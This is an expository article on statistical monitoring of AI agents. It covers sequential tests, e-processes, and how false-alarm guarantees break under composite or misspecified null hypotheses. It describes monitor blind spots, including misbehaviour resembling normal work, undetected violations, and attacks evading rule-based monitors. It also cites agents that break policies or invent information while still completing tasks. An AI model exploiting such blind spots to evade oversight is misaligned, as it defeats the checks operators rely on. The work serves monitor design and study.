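# Composite and Misspecified Null Hypotheses in the Statistical Monitoring of AI Agents

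## How a sequential test limits false alarms

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in steps. It reasons, calls a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, reads the result, and continues until it produces an output. The sequence of steps on one task is the agent's trajectory. Some agent mistakes do damage before the task is over, so developers run monitors that examine each step as it happens and raise an alarm if the agent appears to be misbehaving. Each alarm interrupts a task or calls in a human reviewer, so operators want to limit how often an acceptable agent triggers one. Sequential analysis, the branch of statistics that Abraham Wald and others developed in the 1940s for data arriving one observation at a time, provides such limits.

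### What counts as a false alarm

The monitor tests the null hypothesis that the agent is behaving acceptably against the alternative that it is misbehaving. The false-alarm rate, or Type I error rate, is the probability that the monitor ever raises an alarm when the agent is behaving acceptably. Power is the probability that it raises an alarm when the agent is misbehaving. Both are needed to evaluate a monitor, because a monitor that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero but also zero power.

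*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for language-model agents that uses verifier scores, which are numbers that another model gives to a partial trajectory as a rough measure of its quality. The null hypothesis is that the trajectory will end in a correct answer. A false alarm occurs if the monitor's statistic crosses its threshold at any step of a successful trajectory, however many steps the trajectory has.

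A conventional test limits the false alarm rate only for a single look at the data, typically to 5%. Twenty independent looks at that level produce at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Successive looks at a growing dataset overlap heavily, so this probability rises more slowly, but it still rises. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated a comparison of two groups that did not differ, with a test after every ten subjects per group. Stopping at the first result significant at 5% produced a false positive in 19.5% of studies by the tenth look and in 37.6% by the hundredth. A single test at the end, on the same amount of data, produced a false positive in 5.1% of studies.

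With no limit on the number of looks at the data, common procedures such as the t-test will eventually reject a true null with probability 1 (Ramdas and Wang, 2024, *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*). *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) traces the complaint to William Feller's 1940 criticism of experiments on extra-sensory perception and to Francis Anscombe's 1954 phrase "sampling to a foregone conclusion". Clinical trials handle the problem by using stricter thresholds at a few looks planned in advance. An agent monitor can't easily do the same, because it tests the data after every step and nobody knows beforehand how many steps there will be.

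### Wald's test on a worked example

Suppose an automatic checker examines every step an agent takes. It flags each step independently, with probability 2% if the agent is acceptable and 10% if the agent is misbehaving. How many flags should it take to raise an alarm?

Wald's sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) answers with a running product. After each step it computes a likelihood ratio, the probability of what just happened under the alternative divided by its probability under the null, and multiplies the evidence so far by that ratio. A flagged step has ratio 0.10/0.02, so it multiplies the evidence by 5. An unflagged step has ratio 0.90/0.98, about 0.918, so it takes away roughly 8%. The evidence starts at 1, and after n steps with k flags it stands at

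5^k × (0.90/0.98)^(n − k).

For a promised false-alarm rate of 1%, the alarm sounds when this number reaches 100. Three flags are enough if they fall within the first five steps. Four are enough within the first 25, since 625 × 0.918^21 is about 104. Each additional flag offsets about 19 more unflagged steps, so five flags are enough within the first 45 steps and six within the first 65.

When an agent is misbehaving, the logarithm of the evidence rises by an average of 0.10 × ln 5 + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.98), or about 0.084, per step. This average is the test's growth rate. The logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the estimated time to an alarm is 4.6/0.084, or roughly 55 steps. This estimate assumes that the evidence is exactly 100 when the alarm is raised. It is usually higher, because the evidence can cross 100 only on a flag, which multiplies it by 5, and the true mean is about 62 steps.

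Since each step is just a flag or no flag, binomial probabilities give the test's behaviour when both the 2% and the 10% are correct:

| Steps watched | Flags needed by then | Acceptable agents that have triggered an alarm | Misbehaving agents caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 0.15% | 24% |
| 45 | 5 | 0.29% | 49% |
| 65 | 6 | 0.40% | 67% |
| 105 | 8 | 0.51% | 87% |
| No limit | – | 0.59% | 100% |

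The false-alarm rate stays under 1% no matter how long the monitor runs. But the last column shows that the monitor catches fewer than a quarter of misbehaving agents when a task lasts only 25 steps. No choice of statistic would improve this much, because the checker provides so little information per step.

Checking the results after every step can also reduce the amount of data needed. Ramdas and Wang compare two tests of whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, with both kinds of error held near 5%. The best test with a sample size fixed in advance needs 280 flips. The SPRT stops after about 138 flips on average if the coin is fair and 139 if it is biased. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low has a smaller expected sample size under either hypothesis.

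### Why the threshold works

The guarantee comes from one piece of arithmetic. If the agent is acceptable, the next step multiplies the evidence by 5 with probability 0.02 and by 0.90/0.98 with probability 0.98. The expected multiplier is

0.02 × (0.10/0.02) + 0.98 × (0.90/0.98) = 0.10 + 0.90 = 1.

The null probabilities cancel, leaving the sum of the alternative's probabilities, which is 1. The same cancellation happens for any likelihood ratio whose denominator is the true distribution of the data. The steps don't have to be independent, which matters here because what an agent does at one step depends heavily on what it did earlier. If each ratio uses the probabilities of the next observation given everything before it, the expected multiplier given the past is still exactly 1.

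When the expected multiplier is 1, the average evidence over all runs stays at 1, but most runs sink towards zero while a few climb very high. Over 50 steps, for example, an acceptable agent collects one flag on average, and a run with one flag ends with evidence of about 0.08. If too many runs climbed to 100, the average could not stay at 1. This is the idea behind Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

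The proof takes a few lines. Call the threshold b. Let the evidence run until it first reaches b, and freeze it from then on. Whether it is still running at a given step depends only on earlier steps. If it is running, its next multiplier has expected value 1 given the past, and if it is frozen, it doesn't change. So the frozen evidence has expected value 1 after any number of steps N. Runs that have reached b by step N hold at least b, and all other runs hold at least 0. Therefore

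1 ≥ b × (probability of reaching b by step N),

and the probability of reaching b by step N is at most 1/b. Nothing on the right-hand side depends on N, so the bound also covers the probability of ever reaching b. Setting b = 1/α gives a false-alarm rate of at most α, and for α = 1% the threshold is 100.

### E-values, test supermartingales and e-processes

The proof requires only that the evidence be nonnegative, start at 1, and not grow on average under the null. It therefore holds even when the evidence is not a likelihood ratio, and modern work on sequential testing starts from these properties.

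An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues explain it as a bet. A gambler stakes one unit against the null at odds that would be fair or unfavorable if the null were true. If the null is true, the gambler is unlikely to turn one unit into 100, so doing so gives us a reason to doubt the null.

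A test supermartingale is the step-by-step version, in which the gambler reinvests everything at each step. It is a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and whose expected next value, given the past, is at most its current value under every distribution in the null. If the two are always equal, the process is a test martingale. The running product in the flag example is a test martingale when acceptable agents trigger flags on exactly 2% of steps. If the rate is 1%, the expected multiplier falls to about 0.96, so the process is a supermartingale but not a martingale. Ville's inequality still holds, and the probability of a false alarm is lower than its bound.

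An e-process relaxes the requirement further. Its expected value must be at most 1 under any stopping rule that uses only the data seen so far, but at individual steps its expected next value may exceed its current value. Every test supermartingale is an e-process, but the converse is false. The difference matters when the null is very large. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues point out that for some such nulls, every test supermartingale built on the full data is useless because it can never increase, while useful e-processes exist. Ramdas and Wang show that every sequential test with false-alarm rate α is equivalent to comparing some e-process with 1/α, so working with e-processes excludes no such test.

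Growth rate is a way to choose among valid e-processes. When there is one null distribution and one alternative, and the steps are independent, the likelihood ratio has the largest growth rate of any e-process. That rate equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data from the alternative can be told apart from data from the null. In the flag example, therefore, no e-process can have a growth rate above 0.084. A monitor with a lower growth rate needs proportionally longer to reach the same threshold.

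A test that limits false alarms at every stopping time has less power than a test with a fixed sample size. In Patra and Jha's simulation, a test planned for 200 subjects per group detected a real difference between the groups 52% of the time, while the e-processes had detected it in 17% to 21% of studies by that point. When there was no difference, the e-processes raised false alarms in about 2% of studies over all 100 looks, compared with 37.6% for the unadjusted rule.

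### Overshoot, and two kinds of threshold

The flag monitor's true false-alarm rate is about 0.59%, well below the 1% limit. The gap arises because the proof treats the evidence in every run that crosses the threshold b = 100 as exactly b, when the final flag pushes it past 100, to anywhere up to nearly 500. Statisticians call the excess over 100 "overshoot".

de la Peña, Klass and colleagues (2026), in *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values*, keep the terms that the usual proof throws away. At any step N they obtain an equality,

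1 = b × (probability of crossing by N) + V + D + R,

where V is the expected overshoot, D is what the process has lost because its multipliers averaged less than 1, and R is the expected evidence left on runs that have not crossed. For a likelihood ratio D is zero, and R equals the probability that a misbehaving agent has escaped detection so far. In the flag example after 105 steps the terms are about 0.51 for crossings, 0.36 for overshoot and 0.13 for R, which matches the 13% of misbehaving agents that the monitor has yet to catch. If overshoot is the only loss in the long run, the false-alarm probability is 1 divided by b plus the average overshoot. Here the average overshoot is about 70, and 1/170 gives the 0.59%.

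Two changes to the test remove some of this slack. The simpler one lowers the threshold. For a coin that is either fair or lands heads 60% of the time, de la Peña and colleagues show that a test limited to 150 flips can use a threshold of 13.15 instead of 20 and still keep its false-alarm rate under 5%. This raises its power from 64% to 71%, but the guarantee no longer holds if the test continues past flip 150. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2025) changes the multipliers instead. The method caps each multiplier so that the evidence cannot exceed 1/α, then scales the multipliers up until their expected value is 1 again. The resulting test never stops later than the original. Both changes require knowing the null distribution well enough to compute or simulate with it. The slack also compensates for small errors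 in the null, so an operator who is unsure of the 2% has a reason to keep the slack.

Wald's own thresholds do not guarantee the target error rates. His original test has two boundaries, an upper one for rejecting the null and a lower one for accepting it and stopping. For a target false-alarm rate α and a target miss rate β, he recommended (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). These thresholds would be right if the evidence always landed exactly on a boundary, but it can overshoot, which weakens the guarantees. Fischer and Ramdas state that the false-alarm rate is then at most α/(1 − β), and the two error rates together are at most α + β. With α at 1% and β at 10%, the upper threshold is 90 and the false-alarm bound is 1.11%. With β at 50%, the false-alarm bound is 2%, twice the target. Software packages nevertheless use these approximations. The conservative thresholds 1/α and β guarantee both targets.

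A lower boundary is a poor fit for an agent monitor because monitoring ends once the test accepts the agent. With β at 10%, the flag monitor would accept the agent after 28 steps without a flag, so it would miss a problem that began at step 30. The one-sided version of the test, which stops only to raise an alarm, suits monitoring better. In that version, an alarm threshold of 1/α guarantees that the probability of a false alarm is at most α.

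### What the proof takes for granted

The null so far has been simple, meaning that it is a single distribution. Under it, each step is flagged independently with probability 2%. A composite null is a set of distributions, such as those with any flag rate up to 2%, or those produced by any pattern of behaviour an operator would tolerate. A null is misspecified if it leaves out the distribution that acceptable behaviour produces. Enlarging a null makes misspecification less likely but also makes the null harder to reject. Most real descriptions of acceptable behaviour are vague enough to cause both problems.

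Ville's inequality guarantees a limit on false alarms only if its premises hold. The premise most at risk is that the expected multiplier, given the past, is at most 1 when the agent is acceptable. Misspecification violates this premise if acceptable agents trigger flags more than 2% of the time, because the expected multiplier then exceeds 1 and the proof no longer applies. Under a composite null, the premise must hold for every distribution in the set, but a likelihood ratio built against one convenient member generally satisfies it only for that member.

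The cancellation that makes the expected multiplier 1 also requires the true null probabilities in the denominator. Nobody who monitors a language model through scores has these probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier. The threshold 1/α then no longer guarantees the limit on false alarms, so they choose a threshold from recorded successful trajectories instead. This method assumes that new acceptable trajectories come from the same distribution as the recorded ones, in place of the earlier assumption about expected multipliers.

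A monitor can fail badly even when its null is almost right. The flag monitor's multipliers never exceed 5, but a ratio computed from a continuous score has no such limit. Saha and Ramdas (2024), in *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives*, observe that a single factor close to zero or infinity can ruin the product. One strange but harmless step could then raise the alarm by itself, or erase all the evidence against an agent that should have triggered an alarm.

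The remaining premise is that the evidence starts at 1 only once, and the guarantee covers only that run. An operator who starts a new monitor on each of 1,000 acceptable trajectories, each with a 1% limit, may see up to ten false alarms on average, which is consistent with the theorem. An operator might also reset the evidence to 1 whenever it falls below 1, to catch an agent that turns bad late. Each reset adds value that the expected multipliers do not account for, so the bound of 1/b on the probability of ever raising a false alarm no longer applies.

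## What "the agent is behaving acceptably" can mean as a hypothesis

The flag monitor's null, that the checker flags an acceptable agent on 2% of steps, was easy to test. "The agent is behaving acceptably" specifies neither a number nor a distribution, so whoever builds a monitor has to replace it with a statement about data the monitor can observe. Designers have used four main replacements. The names below are shorthand, not standard terms.

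| Null | What the monitor observes | What the null contains | Acceptable behaviour it leaves out | Unacceptable behaviour it lets in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal-run null | States, actions or tool calls | A model learned from past runs, or a set of such models | New tasks and unusual but harmless routes | Misbehaviour that resembles ordinary work |
| Outcome null | Verifier scores | The score distribution of runs that ended correctly or safely | Good runs with unusual scores | Runs that reach a good result by forbidden means |
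| Rate null | Violations per step or per task | Every process whose chance of a violation, given the past, stays under a stated number | Harmless bursts of flagged steps | Rare but disastrous violations |
| Reference null | Behaviour scores of a reference agent and the current one | Every agent within a stated distance of the reference | Large improvements | The reference agent's own faults |

### Models of normal runs

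*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko et al., 2026) tests whether a running system matches a formal model that gives probabilities for the next state after every history of states and actions. The paper defines a false alarm as an alarm on a system that matches the model. Its false-alarm guarantee therefore concerns agreement with the model, which may or may not describe safe behaviour.

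They also point out that a single model learned from finite data is almost certainly wrong somewhere, so an alarm would be justified before monitoring began. They instead use a null that contains a range of models. In their running example, an agent on a line of cells moves in the intended direction with probability 75%, and the null allows anything from 65% to 85%. A wind that shifts 20 percentage points of probability to the right makes rightward moves succeed 95% of the time and leftward moves 55%, both outside the range. A wind half as strong gives 85% and 65%, which are both within the range, so no valid monitor can reliably detect the weaker wind, however long it runs.

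*TraceAegis* (2025) applies a similar idea to language-model agents, without the probability guarantee. It flags sequences of tool calls that break the expected order or don't fit together in meaning as potential anomalies that need further investigation. This caution is sensible because an unusual sequence may simply come from an unusual request.

Suppose a customer-support agent ran code on 2% of steps in its recorded runs, and the monitor tests this rate against an alternative of 10%. As in the flag example, the monitor multiplies the evidence by 5 for a step that runs code and by 0.918 for any other step. A user then makes the first request for a chart of monthly refunds. The request is legitimate, and the agent runs code on about half its steps. Three code steps among the first five bring the evidence to at least 5^3 × 0.918^2, or about 105, which triggers the alarm. If each step independently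 runs code with probability 50%, the monitor raises an alarm within 25 steps with probability 99.99%. The probability is only 24% for an agent that runs code on 10% of its steps, which is the misbehavior the monitor was designed to detect.

A 50% rate fits the 10% alternative badly, but it fits the 2% null far worse, and the likelihood ratio compares only those two. Widening the null to every rate up to 50% would prevent this alarm, but the null would then include the misbehaving agent that runs code on 10% of steps. A test that limits the false alarm probability to 1% would then flag that agent with probability at most 1%.

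### Markov models that predict violations

ProbGuard and SafetyDrift also learn a model from recorded runs, but they use it to predict violations rather than to test whether a run is normal. In both, the model is a Markov chain, so the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state.

*PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of a run at each moment by a list of true-or-false facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether a household robot is in the kitchen. Counts of how often each state follows each other state define a Markov chain. ProbGuard uses this chain to compute the probability that the run will stay safe, and it intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold θ. The chain describes unsafe runs as well as safe ones, since the household agent ended up unsafe in about 41% of cases without a monitor. A run heading for an accident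 by a common route would fit the chain well, so the chain could not serve as a null hypothesis of normal behaviour.

Wang and colleagues prove a "probably approximately correct" guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ over the sample of recorded runs, the predicted probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one. This limits the prediction error, not the false-alarm rate. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen facts capture everything relevant about the past, and Wang and colleagues say that it does not cover a poor choice of facts. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they calculate that certification needs between 185 and about 100,000 traces, depending on the domain and the method, but their experiments used 30 per scenario.

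Perfect predictions would imply only a weak limit on false alarms. Less than a fraction θ of the runs that trigger an alarm would have stayed safe, so these false alarms make up less than θ of all runs. If s is the share of all runs that stay safe, the false-alarm rate among safe runs is therefore below θ/s. For the household agent s is about 0.59, so a threshold of 0.3 guarantees only a rate below 51%. A 1% limit would need a threshold of about 0.006, far smaller than the permitted prediction error of 0.1. On safe runs in a driving simulator, ProbGuard's measured false-positive rate was 0% at a threshold of 0.3, 75% at 0.5 and 100% at 0.7.

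Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SAFETYDRIFT*, report measured error rates but give no false-alarm guarantee. They sort each moment of a run into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", according to the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful kind of tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. The monitor uses a Markov chain to estimate the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps, and raises an alarm when that chance is too high. With no limit on steps, the chain makes a violation certain from every state, so "this agent will never violate" would be an empty hypothesis. On 72 test runs, the monitor detected 94.7% of the violating runs and flagged 11.8% of the safe ones (four of 34, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 27%). Their statistical test rejects the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the current one,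 although a model with one more step of memory produced identical detection and false-positive rates.

The 11.8% also depends on which tasks supplied the safe runs. Of the 171 runs labelled safe in the whole dataset, 151 were coding or system-administration tasks and 20 were data-handling tasks. All 100 research and communication runs counted as violations, so the dataset contains no acceptable behaviour from which to estimate a false-alarm rate for those tasks.

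### Who decides which runs were acceptable

That 100% violation rate may partly be an artefact of the labels. Fixed rules labelled 85% of the steps and a language model labelled the rest, but neither could check what a message contained. If an agent read customer records, removed the personal details and emailed a clean summary, its email could still be labelled a leak. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate for communication tasks.

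Any null defined by the outcome of recorded runs has the same dependence on its labels. Sadhuka and colleagues use the verifier scores of runs whose final output was correct, and leave the early detection of harmful runs to future work. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) covers both correctness and safety. For mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3-mini judged whether each final answer was correct by comparing it with the known solution. For conversations in which testers tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, the label was a rating of whether the attack had succeeded. The null therefore describes a verdict, either that o3-mini accepted the answer or that the rater thought the attack had failed.

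When a judge wrongly passes bad runs, the null expands to include them, and the false-alarm guarantee then limits alarms on them too. The null shrinks when the judge wrongly fails good runs, so the guarantee doesn't cover similar runs in deployment.

Even perfect correctness labels do not show whether an agent behaved safely. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, examined three models on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. Between 27% and 78% of the successes the benchmark reported were "corrupt", meaning that the task ended in the right state but the agent had broken a policy, invented information or ignored what the user wanted.

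This limits how many corrupt successes a monitor with an outcome null can catch. Suppose it raises an alarm on at most 1% of successful runs. If 27% of successful runs are corrupt, it can flag at most 0.01/0.27, or 3.7%, of the corrupt ones. If 78% are corrupt, it can flag at most 1.3%. A better verifier would not raise this limit, because flagging more corrupt successes would push the alarm rate on successful runs above 1%.

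The figures of 27% and 78% also come from a judge, GPT-5, which was one of the three models under evaluation. Some of the violations such audits find are minor. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which looked for broken rules in runs with a perfect outcome score, counted cases where an agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message. The system's protocol forbids this, but it may not affect the result. No statistical method can decide whether such a run belongs in the null, so the operator has to.

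### Violation rates and reference agents

A rate null requires only that violations be rare, so it doesn't need a detailed model of the agent. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which tests how reliably systems of agents complete their missions, stresses that the limit on the violation rate must hold given everything that has happened so far, not just on average.

In the flag example, suppose 2% of acceptable agents encounter a broken tool that makes the checker flag every step, while the other 98% never receive a flag. The probability of a flag at any given step is still 2%. But an agent with one flag is now certain to get another, and three in a row raise the evidence to 125. So 2% of acceptable agents trigger an alarm, twice the promised rate.

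A rate null also treats all violations as equally serious. An agent that deletes a customer database once in every 200 tasks, but commits no other violations, stays within a limit of one violation per 100 tasks. The measured rate also depends on the detector's accuracy. A judge that misses half the violations halves the measured rate unless the test corrects for its errors.

With a reference null, the operator doesn't have to define a violation. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) gives the same prompts to a reference model and the current model and scores every answer between 0 and 1 for a behaviour such as toxicity. The null is that the two distributions of scores lie within a distance ε of each other. The distance is the largest difference, over a chosen family of neural networks, between a network's average output on one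 distribution and its average output on the other. If ε is zero, any detectable change in the distribution of scores is a reason for an alarm.

This distance has no direction, so a model that has become much less toxic falls outside the null, just like one that has become much more toxic. The null also contains models that have started to do harm in ways that a toxicity score doesn't measure.

A reference can still reveal changes that a count of violations would miss. *From Admission to Invariants* (2026) compares an agent with a snapshot taken when the operator first admitted it. In one example, 72% of the tools in the first run are safe, while 70% of those in the later run are what the paper calls boundary tools. The violation rate is zero in both runs because the agent breaks no enforced rule.

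Operators eventually replace their reference agents. If each accepted update becomes the new reference, ten updates that each stay within ε of the reference they replace can take the agent up to 10ε from where it started. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) therefore tests each new reference against its predecessor and adds up the permitted losses. It also notes that these checks don't prove the first reference was good.

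### Why the null is composite in practice

All four nulls are harder to specify when an agent does more than one kind of work. In SafetyDrift's data, the share of runs labelled violations is 3% for coding, 4% for system administration, 80% for data handling and 100% for research and communication. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that a monitor tuned to communication tasks would flag too many system-administration runs, and one tuned to system administration would miss violations in communication tasks.

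Acceptable behaviour varies with more than the task. Users phrase requests differently, developers edit the system prompt, and a new model version may solve the same problem in different steps. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) adds that the documents an agent searches and the interfaces of its tools change over time, and that the agent may learn new ways of using them. Each combination of these conditions gives acceptable behaviour a different distribution, so a null that covers them all must be composite.

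Pooling the recorded runs produces a single distribution, but that distribution applies only to a task drawn at random from the pool. Suppose 90% of tasks are routine, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and 10% are unusual, with a rate of 9.1%. The overall rate is 1%, which meets the target, but a user who sends only unusual tasks gets a false alarm on 9.1% of acceptable runs. To protect that user, the monitor would have to keep the rate at or below 1% for each kind of task, as a test of a composite null requires.

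The alternative is a separate null for each situation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends a baseline that depends on the scenario class and the agent's accumulated state, and repeated runs to measure normal variation. This takes a lot of data. Four task types, three model versions and five sets of tools make 60 combinations. A dataset the size of SafetyDrift's, with 357 runs, would provide about six runs for each. The monitor must also identify which situation the agent is in. If SafetyDrift's monitor misclassifies a system-administration task as a communication task, its false-positive rate rises, and the opposite error lowers its detection rate.

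### Swapping the hypotheses

A null hypothesis that is too wide is harder to notice than one that is too narrow, because misbehaving agents pass and nobody reviews their runs. When the null is too narrow, acceptable agents trigger alarms, and the people who review the alarms will notice. A low false-alarm rate does not show that the null is narrow enough, since a monitor that never raises an alarm also has a low false-alarm rate.

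An operator who cares more about missed detections can swap the hypotheses, as Sadhuka and colleagues note in a footnote. The null is then that the agent is misbehaving, and the monitor looks for evidence against that. In the flag example, the multipliers become their reciprocals, so a flagged step divides the evidence by 5 and an unflagged step multiplies it by about 1.089. The monitor clears the agent when the evidence reaches 100, and Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever clearing a misbehaving agent to 1%.

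However, the monitor needs at least 55 steps to clear an agent, and it can clear one that early only if no step is flagged, which happens for 33% of acceptable agents. Clearance takes about 90 steps on average. On a 25-step task the monitor can't clear any agent, so an operator who insists on the 1% limit has to treat every run as suspect.

Some proposals for approving agents already place the burden of proof on showing that the agent is acceptable. The test in *agent-risk* (2026) certifies an agent with probability at most α if every episode carries at least a stated probability of harm. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the null is that the system is not reliable enough, and α limits the chance of ever issuing a false certificate. That certificate is permanent once issued, and a check of the software confirmed that a certified process keeps it through 340 consecutive failures. Agents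 therefore still need monitoring after they are certified.

Schirmer and colleagues get the same kind of guarantee in a different way. They still raise an alarm when the score is low, but they use recorded unsafe runs to choose a threshold that keeps the rate of missed detections under a limit. The rate stayed under the limit in their experiments on mathematics problems, but when they set the limit low, the false-alarm rate was high, especially for the stronger of the two models they monitored. They knew of no earlier monitoring tool for language models that guaranteed such a limit.

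The main difficulty with either approach is describing misbehaviour. The swapped flag test remains valid if the checker flags a misbehaving agent on more than 10% of steps, because extra flags only lower the evidence. At 5%, the expected multiplier is 1.044, which is above 1, so the guarantee fails. If the checker cannot detect the misbehaviour, it flags the agent on 2% of steps, and the monitor clears that agent as readily as an acceptable one. A null of "misbehaving" therefore has to include every form that misbehaviour might take. *Why Formal Monitors Fail* (Zhang, 2026) found that one fixed set of rules caught from 6% to 75% of attacks across eight language models, because the attacks took many more forms on some models than on others.

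The hypothesis that a system has a failure somewhere is even harder to refute, because an auditor who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong places. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) tests a narrower null hypothesis, that a particular auditor has a strategy that will uncover a failure within a stated budget. Rejecting this null is evidence that the auditor has no such strategy, but it doesn't establish that the system has no failures.

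Unsafe runs are also hard to collect. In the method of Schirmer and colleagues, a limit of ε on the average missed-detection rate requires at least 1/ε − 1 unsafe runs, or 99 for a 1% limit, even if the threshold catches every one. SafetyDrift's 157 coding and system-administration runs contain six violations, enough for a limit of about 14%. At that frequency, collecting 99 violations would take roughly 2,600 runs. Testers can produce unsafe runs faster by provoking the agent, but the method assumes that recorded runs come from the same distribution as deployment runs. The limit would then apply only to misbehaviour like the kind the testers provoked.

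## The error rate of a sequential test whose null is wrong

Any null an operator chooses will be at least slightly wrong, because its numbers come from limited data. The usual false-alarm guarantee doesn't cover this case. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), for example, gives a guarantee for a monitor that checks whether a predictive model's calibration has shifted, but it holds only if the null is true. If the null is wrong but the steps are independent, a single number h determines how far the false-alarm probability can rise.

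### The exponent h

Let Z be the logarithm of the test's multiplier at one step, and let P be the distribution that acceptable behaviour really follows. Suppose that Z has a negative mean under P but is sometimes positive. The evidence against an acceptable agent then tends to shrink, with occasional jumps upwards. Now find the number h above 0 for which

E_P[exp(hZ)] = 1.

Since exp(hZ) is the multiplier raised to the power h, this equation makes the evidence raised to the power h a test martingale under P. The evidence reaches 1/α exactly when its h-th power reaches (1/α)^h, so Ville's inequality gives

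probability of ever raising a false alarm ≤ α^h.

The existence of h follows from the shape of E_P[exp(rZ)] as r increases from 0. The curve starts at 1 and falls at first, because its initial slope is the mean of Z, which is negative. It bends upwards throughout, and it eventually rises without limit because Z is sometimes positive. It therefore returns to 1 exactly once, at r = h. MIT OpenCourseWare's chapter on random walks uses the same conditions to show that the probability of ever crossing a threshold falls exponentially with the threshold's height. The chapter also assumes that the expectation is finite for some positive r. Heavy-tailed scores can violate that assumption, in which case h may not exist.

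When the null is correct, the expected multiplier is 1, so h = 1 and the bound is the nominal α. If the expected multiplier is above 1, the curve passes 1 before r reaches 1, so h is below 1 and the bound exceeds α. If the expected multiplier is below 1, h is above 1 and the bound is smaller than α. For example, if acceptable agents trigger flags on 1% of steps and the null assumes 2%, h is about 1.63, and a nominal bound of 1% becomes about 0.05%.

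The bound also holds without independence, as long as the expected value of exp(hZ), given the past, is at most 1 after every possible history.

The exponent goes back to Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Wald's operating characteristic function gives the probability that the test accepts the null when the data follow any distribution, including one that matches neither hypothesis. For an upper threshold A and a lower threshold B, and ignoring overshoot, the probability of rejecting the null is

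(1 − B^h) / (A^h − B^h).

A one-sided monitor has no lower threshold, so B is 0 and the expression reduces to 1/A^h, which is α^h. MIT OpenCourseWare lectures derive Wald's identity, the result behind this formula, by stopping a product martingale when it crosses a threshold.

*Impact of correlated neural activity on decision making performance* (2012) uses the same root to calculate the accuracy and speed of a decision model that compares spike counts from two pools of neurons. When the correct hypothesis is in the numerator of the likelihood ratio, the root for a correct model is h = −1 instead of h = 1.

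### The flag monitor with a true rate of 4%

Suppose acceptable agents trigger flags on 4% of steps, while the monitor still tests 2% against 10%. With the monitor's multipliers of 5 and 0.918, the equation for h is

0.04 × 5^h + 0.96 × 0.918^h = 1,

and its solution is about 0.27. With α at 1%, the bound is 0.01^0.27, or about 28%. A two-point error in the flag rate has therefore raised the limit on false alarms from 1% to 28%.

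Overshoot makes the true probability somewhat lower. The evidence is between 100 and 500 when the alarm sounds, so its h-th power is between about 3.5 and 5.4. The expected value of that power stays at 1, and runs that never cross the threshold eventually contribute nothing to it. So the false-alarm probability is between 1/5.4 and 1/3.5, or 18% and 28%. A closer calculation gives about 25%. *Exact Calculations for Sequential Tests Based on Bernoulli Trials* (1985), a US Census Bureau report, gives methods for computing such probabilities exactly in tests with two thresholds.

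The same calculation for other flag rates gives:

| True flag rate of acceptable agents | h | Bound when α is 1% | False-alarm rate with no limit on steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 1% | 0.59% |
| 3% | 0.59 | 6.6% | 4.8% |
| 4% | 0.27 | 28% | 25% |
| 4.5% | 0.13 | 54% | 50% |
| 5.03% or more | none | none | 100% |

The overshoot that kept the correct test's false-alarm rate well below its limit gives little protection when the null is wrong. At a true rate of 3%, the false-alarm rate is already almost five times the 1% limit.

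### When a false alarm becomes certain

The last row of the table begins where the mean of Z changes sign. A flag adds 1.609 to the logarithm of the evidence, and a step without a flag subtracts 0.085. These changes average to zero when the flag rate is 0.085/(1.609 + 0.085), or about 5.03%. Above that rate the evidence drifts upwards, and by the law of large numbers it eventually passes any threshold. When the rate equals this value the evidence has no drift, but random fluctuations still eventually take it past any threshold.

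The average evidence over all runs therefore starts to grow at a lower flag rate than the evidence in a typical run. Above a flag rate of 2%, the expected multiplier exceeds 1 and the guaranteed limit no longer holds. At 4%, for example, the expected multiplier is 1.08, so the average evidence grows by 8% per step. The evidence in a typical run still shrinks, and a small number of runs with many flags account for the growth in the average. The evidence in a typical run grows only when the flag rate exceeds 5.03%.

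*Mismatched Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Boroumand and Guillén i Fàbregas, 2021) proves a corresponding result for Wald's test with two thresholds. A test is mismatched when the distributions in its likelihood ratio differ from those that generate the data. If the mismatch reverses the drift under one hypothesis, the error probability under that hypothesis tends to 1 as both thresholds become stricter.

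Stricter thresholds can therefore raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose acceptable agents trigger flags on 6% of steps, and the monitor clears an agent when the evidence falls to 0.1. With an alarm threshold of 100, Wald's formula gives a false-alarm rate of about 52%. If the operator changes the thresholds to 10,000 and 0.01, the rate rises to about 68%, because the evidence has more time to drift upward before it reaches either threshold.

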